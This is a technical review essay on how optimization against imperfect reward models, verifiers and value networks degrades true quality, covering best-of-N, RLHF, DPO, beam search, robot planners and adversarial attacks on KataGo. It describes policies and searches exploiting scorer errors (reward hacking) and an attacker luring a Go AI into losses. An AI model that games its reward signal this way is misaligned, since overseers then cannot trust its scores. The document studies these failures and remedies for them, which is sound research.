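$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The part in brackets is the gold score gained per unit of distance. For best-of-N, it falls linearly with $d$. For reinforcement learning, it falls by a fixed amount each time $d$ doubles, so it declines much more slowly at large distances. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods.

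The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$.

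Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL. For best-of-N, halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

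One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model clearly makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not any difference between the gold model and what people want.

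### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-N both to improve and to over-optimize. Some of that KL may come from changes that don't affect the score, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that training is less prone to over-optimization. Best-of-N stays close to the original policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step starts from an already altered policy, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

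An ideally trained policy would not need this extra KL. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-16 then has an average score of 0.941 and a KL of 1.835 nats. The lowest KL that gives the same average is 1.833 nats, and ideal training with a KL penalty would produce the policy that reaches it. If the scores are normally distributed instead, the ideal policy needs 1.56 nats to match best-of-16's average, which is still less than best-of-16 uses.

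Khalaf and colleagues made the match even closer with *best-of-Poisson*, which sets the number of answers to one plus a Poisson random variable and keeps the best. For evenly spread scores, its KL is never more than about 0.007 nats above that of the ideal policy with the same average score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives a formula for the distance between best-of-N and the ideal KL-constrained policy as answers become very long. In theory, selection and training can produce nearly the same answers, including the same bad ones. The extra KL in the 2022 experiment came from how the training algorithm worked, so it is weak evidence about amortized policies in general. In practice, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), best-of-N often achieves a higher win rate at the same KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

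The proxy score is a fairer basis for comparison because both methods are designed to raise it. On that basis, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially gained less gold score for the same proxy score, but later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. This is some evidence in favour of training, although it comes from one experiment with one algorithm and one family of models.

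### Newer models and more data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new questions, with $N$ up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats).

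The peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. With error-free labels, this formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation between proxies, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified model in which true worth is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

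Here $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the question. Optimization pressure can raise true worth only up to a limit set by the data. Once that limit is reached, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion or more.

Aouad and colleagues then replaced best-of-N with the ideal form of KL-penalized training, reweighting the same 8,192 answers in proportion to an exponential of their proxy scores. The results followed the same formula, with an almost identical fit. This supports the theoretical match between the two methods, but they didn't train a policy. Training, unlike reweighting, can produce answers that the original model never gave.

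A smaller replication also found that proxy scores can predict gold scores poorly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model using best-of-N with $N$ up to 405. The answers selected by the standard kind had the highest proxy scores of the three sets but the lowest scores from the gold model.

### Training without a separate reward model

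*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It relies on the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant},$$

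so every policy implies a reward for each answer. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, DPO adjusts the policy to reduce

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability. The model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no answers during training.

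Even so, such models over-optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

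As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose KL limits, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form they had used for best-of-N. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the decline whether search or training caused it.

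Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If training halves both, the loss doesn't change, but the lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody compared. In their experiments, even the preferred answers became less likely during training. As this happened, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't solve the problem.

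This is strong evidence that over-optimization doesn't require search. These models neither compared options when they answered nor explored new answers during training.

### A judge that keeps training the policy

In online DPO, the model explores by writing two new answers to each prompt and learning from a judge's choice between them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used this method in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* to train models to write stories. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on Reddit votes, matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train the policies.

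The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before its verdict reached a gold rating of 803 Elo, then fell to 501. An untrained copy of the same judge produced a policy that ended at 542. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak. Those policies later lost an average of 60 points, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

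These differences may not come from the reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared some quirks with the verdict-only judges. A different language model preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

The experiment still shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary stories doesn't predict how reliable it will remain when a policy is trained against it. A stronger KL penalty also isn't always better. With a verdict-only judge, weakening the penalty by a factor of 50 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

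One trained policy with a high gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line. Best-of-N would be unlikely to do this, because it can make any kind of answer at most $N$ times as common as it was in the original model, while training has no such limit. With $N=16$, the original model would already have had to use that line in about 6% of its stories for best-of-N to reach 94%.

### Hedging on the score

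Most recent work on selection tries to prevent the decline at large $N$. *Soft best-of-N* draws $N$ answers and then chooses among them at random, favouring higher scores. The probability of choosing answer $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda S_j}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. With $\lambda=0$, the scores have no effect, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N.

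Khalaf and colleagues call choosing a moderate setting *hedging*, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds such a setting. It takes a sample of answers with proxy and true scores, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. It then looks for the setting where slightly more selection would neither raise nor lower the average true score. For soft best-of-N, this is where proxy and true scores are no longer correlated, on average, among the answers it selects.

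In one test, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a proxy reward that matched the true reward except among the best summaries, which it ranked in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, hedging improved the true reward by 10% over best-of-N once $N$ reached about 50.

They also trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 verdicts from a gold model, and used them to select from 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Where ordinary best-of-N made true reward rise and then fall as $N$ increased, hedged soft best-of-N matched the peak and then kept true reward nearly level.

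Over-optimization was more common when the proxies had less training data or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some proxies behaved differently from those of Gao and colleagues. True reward fell from the start with some of them, so the best strategy was to ignore their scores. With others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large $N$, which Khalaf and colleagues call *reward grokking*. A developer who hedged after seeing only the early decline would miss the later gain.

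HedgeTune works only if new questions resemble the ones in its calibration sample, and it applies the same setting to all of them.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) how good selection can be when the reward model is accurate on average. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between score and true worth over the original model's answers. They also measure *coverage*, which is how readily the original model produces good answers, with a coefficient $C$ that is lower when coverage is better. If 2% of the model's answers are correct, $C$ for correct answers is 50.

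Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap between best-of-N and a policy that gives good answers is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

with true worth measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The left term is the risk that the sample contains no good answer. The right term is the risk from errors in the score. Since best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely, the mean squared error among its selected answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the error term is 0.2 at $N=16$ and 0.5 at $N=100$.

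Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can be about this large. It is worst when errors are rare but big. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it rates one answer in 400 as perfect when that answer is worthless. Then $\varepsilon=0.05$, and best-of-400 will include such an answer 63% of the time. In the earlier example with independent Gaussian errors, larger $N$ always helped, so the bound describes the worst case rather than the typical one.

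Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each sampled answer the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{S_i-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and the algorithm chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. For example, take four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and let $\beta=0.2$. The algorithm sets $\lambda=0.4$, which gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. If it draws an answer in proportion to these weights, it returns the top answer 75% of the time and the next one 25% of the time.

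The algorithm weights answers linearly by score, whereas soft best-of-N weights them exponentially. This means no answer can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was, however many the algorithm samples. This limit works like a quantilizer's and guarantees that performance won't drop below a certain level as $N$ grows. However, the best $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, and developers usually know neither.

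Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and sampling up to 8,192 answers. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to taking a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ but left $N$ at its maximum for best-of-N.

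### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unusual answers instead of limiting selection as a whole. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. When the network's prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

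The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a fairly weak reward model. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
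| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with $N$ when the penalty is used, but the table shows a slight drop from the peak, part of which may be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward model, was nearly as good as combining the two on GSM8K and better on the two harder sets. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long solution to a problem about laundry that took half of the wrong person's total. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. This solution also didn't give its final answer in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from choosing answers in the right format.

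The penalty misses errors in familiar answers and may also cause an original, correct solution to lose to an ordinary one. A more accurate predictor doesn't necessarily help. In the researchers' tests, larger predictors had about half the error on the reward model's activations but led to slightly worse choices. The researchers suggest that the larger predictors also became good at predicting activations for unusual answers, which made prediction error less useful as a warning.

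### Whether training is gentler

In these experiments, training a policy seems no less vulnerable to reward model errors than search, though it is vulnerable in a different way. The best evidence that training is less vulnerable is that reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score than best-of-N in 2022. However, ideal versions of the two methods choose nearly the same answers, and policies trained in several different ways got worse as training continued.

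Search has a practical limit that training lacks. Best-of-N must sample about 2.7 times as many answers for each additional nat of KL divergence from the original model, so reaching 20 nats would take over a billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning can keep moving away from the original model by running for longer, and the trained policy then needs to generate only one answer per question. Amortization can therefore allow strong optimization against the reward model with little compute per question after training.

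The examples also fit the earlier argument that search can exploit a scorer's one-off errors, while a trained policy tends to learn its general weaknesses. The tornado appeared in a single absurd answer, whereas one trained policy opened 94% of its stories with the same line. Developers may notice such a habit more easily than scattered mistakes, but it will affect most of what the model writes until they retrain it.

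The remedies differ too. When selecting the best answer, a developer can reduce $N$ or penalize unfamiliar answers without changing the model. During training, the developer can stop early or collect new judgments as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model at regular intervals over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

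A cleaner comparison would train a policy to imitate the answers that best-of-N selects. The same scorer would then apply the same pressure to both, so any remaining difference in true quality would come from amortization. The imitating policy might fail to learn some one-off errors, or it might generalize them to questions where best-of-N would have chosen well.

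## Planning several steps ahead with an imperfect scorer

Best-of-N compares finished answers. A planner that looks ahead must also choose how many steps to simulate before applying its scorer. Simulating more steps can correct the scorer's mistakes, because the planner computes what follows from a move instead of relying on the scorer's estimate. It also multiplies the number of outcomes the planner compares, which raises the chance that one of them scores far above its true value.

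### What an extra step changes

A chess program that evaluates positions by counting pieces will take a defended pawn with its queen if it looks only one move ahead, because it counts the pieces before the opponent recaptures. If it looks two moves ahead, it counts them after the queen is lost and rejects the capture.

Suppose a planner has $A$ actions at each step, simulates $d$ steps, and then asks a value network $\hat V$ how good the resulting situation $s_d$ is. The score of a plan is

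$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^d\,\hat V(s_d),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With an exact simulator, only the last term can be wrong. Its weight shrinks as $d$ grows, but $A^d$ plans now compete for the top score. Take four actions, $\gamma=0.99$, equally good plans, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning plan's score is then too high by 1.0 on average at one step and by 2.7 at four. For deeper searches the overestimate is roughly $\gamma^d\sqrt{2d\ln A}$, which keeps growing until the planner looks about 50 steps ahead.

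Planning several steps ahead with an imperfect scorer runs into the optimizer's curse with exponentially many options. In practice, the rewards along the way help separate good plans from bad ones, and the scorer tends to make similar errors in neighbouring situations. Whether planning further ahead helps therefore depends on the problem.

### Game trees where deeper search plays worse

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that searching deeper does not always improve play, although it had helped early chess programs and most researchers assumed it would help in general. In Nau's trees, every position where the choice matters has $m$ good moves and $n$ bad ones, and the evaluation errors are independent. For nearly all such trees, as the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the chance of choosing a good move approaches $m/(m+n)$, the same as picking at random. As the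 program carries its evaluations back up a deep tree, all the moves tend to get the same value.

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the same effect in a game that people could play. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half, until a single square remains and decides the winner. The obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the ones. When 14 moves remained and only one choice was winning, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 60.1% of the time, and one that looked 12 moves ahead did so 50.1% of the time.

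The count becomes much more reliable towards the end of the game. With three moves left, it identifies the winning move 95% of the time without any deeper search. Deep search evaluates positions closer to the end of the game, so it was using better evaluations than shallow search, but it still made worse decisions.

Nau then changed how he filled in the board so that a position's strength changed only a little with each move. In this version, searching 12 moves ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 87.7% to 98.1%. He suggested that chess and checkers are more like this second game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

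Nau, Luštrek and colleagues returned to the question in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), thirty years after the first result. They found that deeper search does the most harm when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation has only a few possible levels, as summarized by Nguyen and Ramanujan in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). The problem isn't widespread in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah. It also occurs in tasks without an opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, a large study of pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, deeper look-ahead quite commonly led to worse moves.

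Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem extends the result to Monte Carlo tree search, even with perfect evaluations. But it requires the search to explore extremely widely. For 1,000 simulations, the constant that controls exploration must be at least about 8,500, compared with a textbook value of about 1.4. At that setting the search averages over good and bad replies almost equally, so the theorem has little bearing on a normally tuned program. Their experiments on invented games are more relevant, and in some of these more search also led to worse decisions.

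### Search that reaches unfamiliar positions

In Nau's trees, the errors were spread evenly over all positions. A learned value network is usually accurate about positions that were common in training and inaccurate about others, and a search can lead straight to the positions it scores inaccurately.

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) took published agents that play Atari games at a superhuman level and added a search over every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. The search ran on the game's own emulator, so its simulated steps were exact. Even so, the search often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play. Scores fell most when it looked only one step ahead.

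In one frame of Breakout, the ball is dropping and the paddle should go left. Without search, the agent gives "left" the highest value. One-step search simulates each move and evaluates the resulting position. The position after moving left gets the lowest value, so the search moves right. That low value is accurate, because the agent is about to lose the ball. The values of the other positions should also be low, but the agent had almost always gone left in such situations during training, so it had little experience of what follows the other moves and overestimated them. One-step search chose the same move as the original agent in only 18% of positions in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

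This can happen even when the estimates aren't too high on average. Suppose the agent's usual move is worth 1 more than each of three alternatives, and the errors in the estimates all average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the usual move and 2 for the others. The search will choose one of the worse moves about 67% of the time, because the moves with the noisiest estimates are the most likely to get extreme scores.

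Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from every plan that starts with a move other than the agent's own. The penalty depends on how much the value estimates differ before and after one simulated step. With the correction, scores rose steadily with search depth, and at four steps they were often more than double the original agent's. The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty, so the gains are somewhat overstated. In Asteroids, plain search worked as well as the corrected version.

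A second remedy is to use the search during training, so that the network learns the values of the positions the search reaches. Agents trained this way needed no penalty. After two days of training in Asteroids, they scored 2,093 with one-step search and 17,929 with four-step search. AlphaZero's value network has the same advantage because it learns from games played using its own search.

### Searching over steps of reasoning

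Several of the same researchers later asked how widely a language model should search (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026, *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*). They studied *beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions and extends them together. A beam search of width $k$ generates $k$ possible next steps for each of its $k$ partial solutions. A scorer rates all $k^2$ candidates, and the search keeps the best $k$.

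Their theory assumes that a pool of $n$ candidates contains one correct step, whose quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$. Every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the wrong candidates then benefits from about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ of lucky noise. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives what they call the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

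For $\Delta/\sigma$ of 1, 2 and 3, the largest useful pool is about 2.6, 8.4 and 91 candidates. These pools allow beam widths of 1, 2 and 9, respectively. By this formula, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One was a process reward model, trained to judge whether a step is correct. The other was *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the language model, and the search selected the candidates with the lowest perplexity. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly at beam width 1, which involves no selection, and at beam width 4.

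| Model | Trained step scorer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 75.1% | 71.3% → 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% → 65.4% | 59.7% → 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% → 51.2% | 42.4% → 38.5% |

The trained scorer added 3.4 to 8.9 points. Scoring by perplexity left Qwen's result unchanged and lowered the other two models' results by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Those two declines may be partly chance, since the figures at width 4 have standard errors of 3.4 and 2.7 points. The search never went wider than 4, so the experiment didn't reach the width at which the trained scorer should start to fail.

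The results show that the scorer's quality matters a great deal, but they only weakly support the formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ for either scorer. They inferred that the ratio was low for perplexity and higher for the trained scorer from whether search had helped.

The formula estimates roughly when some wrong candidate can be expected to outscore the correct one, which is not the point where searching becomes worse than not searching. If $\Delta$ were zero, all $n$ candidates would be equally likely to get the top score, so the correct one would get it $1/n$ of the time. Raising its score by $\Delta$ can only improve its chances. So under the theory's own assumptions, the top-scoring candidate is always more likely to be correct than one picked at random. With $\Delta/\sigma=1$ and 16 candidates, far more than the supposed limit of 2.6, the top-scoring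 candidate is correct about 26% of the time and a random one 6%. Dalal and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their limit is conservative and that wider search may keep helping beyond it.

Accuracy can therefore fall only if the scorer's errors favour bad steps. Scoring by perplexity could easily produce such errors, because a step that repeats the question is very predictable but brings the solution no closer, and a popular misconception may be more predictable than the truth.

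A closer look at Mistral's biology questions doesn't settle whether this happened. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates scored within 0.1 of each other, and in one case the search dropped the right answer over a difference of 0.009. Near-ties make the choice almost random, which would explain Qwen's flat results but not a decline. Dalal and colleagues also found 25 questions that the model got right without search and wrong with it, and the wrong solutions consistently had the better scores. But a search that keeps high-scoring candidates will end up with high scores whether its answers are right or wrong. A better test would compare the perplexity of correct and incorrect next steps from the same partial solution.

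### Robots that simulate before they act

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting known errors into the scorer for a simulated robot arm. A network used camera images and an instruction to propose up to 75 short sequences of actions at each decision. A verifier simulated five control steps of each sequence and scored them, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The researchers either added noise of about 10 centimetres to the verifier's predicted object positions, or made its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The arm being controlled always followed the correct physics.

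Across 60 cases, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely when it took the first proposal. Choosing from 75 proposals raised this to 47.0% with the flawed verifiers and 49.8% with a perfect one, so the flawed verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain. The share of attempts with a violation, such as touching a simulated human hand, fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one, so the flawed verifiers achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction.

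Results for some groups of tasks got worse as the number of candidates rose. In the hardest tasks near people, when the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so some of the declines probably reflect chance. When they increased the number of attempts for the hardest tasks near people, safe completion fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 64%.

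The researchers also counted unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe. They used the same sets of 75 candidates, with noise in the predicted positions, and a rule that accepts only actions predicted to be safe. The rule made 95 such mistakes when choosing from the first five candidates and 161 when choosing from all 75. It can't prevent these mistakes because it relies on the verifier's own predictions. Part of the increase may come from harder decisions, because the five-candidate count leaves out 268 cases in which the rule found no acceptable action.

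Choosing less sharply, with soft best-of-N, helped with two of the three errors. When the arm responded too weakly in the simulation, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The perfect verifier reached 49.8%, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even the perfect verifier predicted only five control steps, so it could miss later problems.

### Plans scored by learned preferences

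The errors in that experiment were artificial. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied errors that arose naturally in scorers trained on people's choices between pairs of short robot clips. Their planner starts from a policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations. At each step, it makes 256 noisy variations of the policy's next 20 actions, scores them, and executes the first action of their weighted average. A hard search puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plan, while a gentle search spreads it out. The table shows the results when a simulated arm had to open a drawer.

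| How the arm chose its actions | Drawer opened | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no search | 10 of 10 | 898 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 10 of 10 | 1,090 |
| Hard search, scorer trained on 500 computer-labelled pairs | 11 of 20 | 504 |
| Hard search, scorer trained on 300 human-labelled pairs | 0 of 20 | 216 |

The search worked well with the true reward, but with the scorer trained on human labels, its return was 76% lower than the policy's without planning. In one recorded attempt, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

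This scorer had passed the usual check, since it agreed with 97% of the human judgments held back from training. It failed because of the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person couldn't tell apart. When the researchers replaced all the labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used the true order and left out those 55 pairs. A planner compares many slightly different versions of one movement, so it depends on the distinctions that people find hard to make.

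Bakshi and Bose derive a simple rule for gentle search. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true return among the planner's own candidates, $\sigma_J$ the spread of their true returns, and $s$ how far the weights depart from equal. Then

$$\text{true gain} = \rho\,\sigma_J\,s.$$

Accuracy on the training clips doesn't appear in this formula, and it predicted $\rho$ poorly. The scorer trained on 500 pairs was 88% accurate on new clips, but its correlation with true return among the planner's candidates was 0.07.

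They also prove a worst-case bound similar to the $\sqrt{N}$ bound for best-of-N. If the scorer's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the candidates, the highest-scoring of 256 plans can fall short of its predicted gain by about $16\,\sigma_e$, compared with only about $2.8\,\sigma_e$ if the errors are independent and normal.

In a window-opening task, search helped with every scorer, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. On the drawer task, hard search was safe with a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs. With a budget of 500 labeled pairs, taking half of them from the planner's own attempts raised the return from 504 to 834.

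Search could fail even with the true reward if it didn't look far enough ahead. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, hard search with the true reward scored 396, less than the imitating policy's 502. The robot usually fell over before the end, and 20-step plans were too short to foresee the fall. A longer search might have helped, as it does for the chess program that takes the defended pawn.

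### How far search protected Go programs

In the Atari and robot experiments, the planner's own search found the scorer's errors. When the planner plays against an opponent, the opponent can look for those errors, and the planner's search may then work as a defence.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo has the same basic design as AlphaZero. The attacker could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, and its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. The attacker loses to human amateurs.

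| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining over 2,000 times as many raised its share of wins from about 3% to 28%. The last two rows are approximate because they rest on only 50 games each, but the overall improvement is clear. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

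Search helped because the capture follows from the rules of the game, so a program that looks far enough ahead will find it. It didn't help more because the same network guides the search. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. If the policy assigns the capturing moves a low probability and the value network confidently predicts that the stones are safe, the search will probably run few simulations of the capture.

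An earlier attack exploited a simpler error that search could fix. It led KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but when KataGo did search, it worked only if the amount of search was very small. A rule against early passing stopped it completely.

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then won almost no games. After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it examined 100,000. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), an even later network, examining 512 positions per move, lost 91% of its games to a new attack in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This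 attack was less effective against deeper search than the ring attacks were.

Search therefore seems to have protected KataGo better after training had partly corrected its network. Against the retrained attacker, examining about 24 times as many positions cut KataGo's losses by more than half, although this estimate relies on a sample of only 40 games. Before the correction, examining about 240 times as many positions had cut its losses by only a sixth.

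## Whether more computing at answer time makes frontier AI more search-driven

When KataGo gets more computing time per move, all of it goes into one search tree. A language model can use extra computing in several ways, some of which involve no search. A user who picks a higher effort setting may get a longer chain of thought, an answer selected from several attempts, or a team of agents working on different parts of the task. Test-time compute can therefore rise without the system comparing more options.

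### Ways to spend the computing

| Where the computing goes | What the system compares | What does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A longer chain of thought | Sometimes a few ideas, sometimes nothing | The model's own judgment |
| Many samples and a majority vote | Final answers, by how often they occur | Nothing |
| Many samples and a selector | Complete answers | A reward model, a verifier or the model itself |
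| Tree or evolutionary search | Partial solutions or programs, over many rounds | A value network, tests or a proof checker |
| A team of agents | Nothing if they divide the task, whole attempts if they compete | Often another agent |

A longer chain of thought is the hardest of these to classify. The board-game traces described earlier compared several first moves, but a model that adds up 500 numbers in writing also produces a long chain without comparing any options. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contrasts the model's use of computing with majority voting and tree search. The model writes little on simple problems and more on hard ones, although it sometimes overthinks the simple ones. The length of a trace therefore indicates how hard the problem was for the model better than it indicates how many options the model considered.

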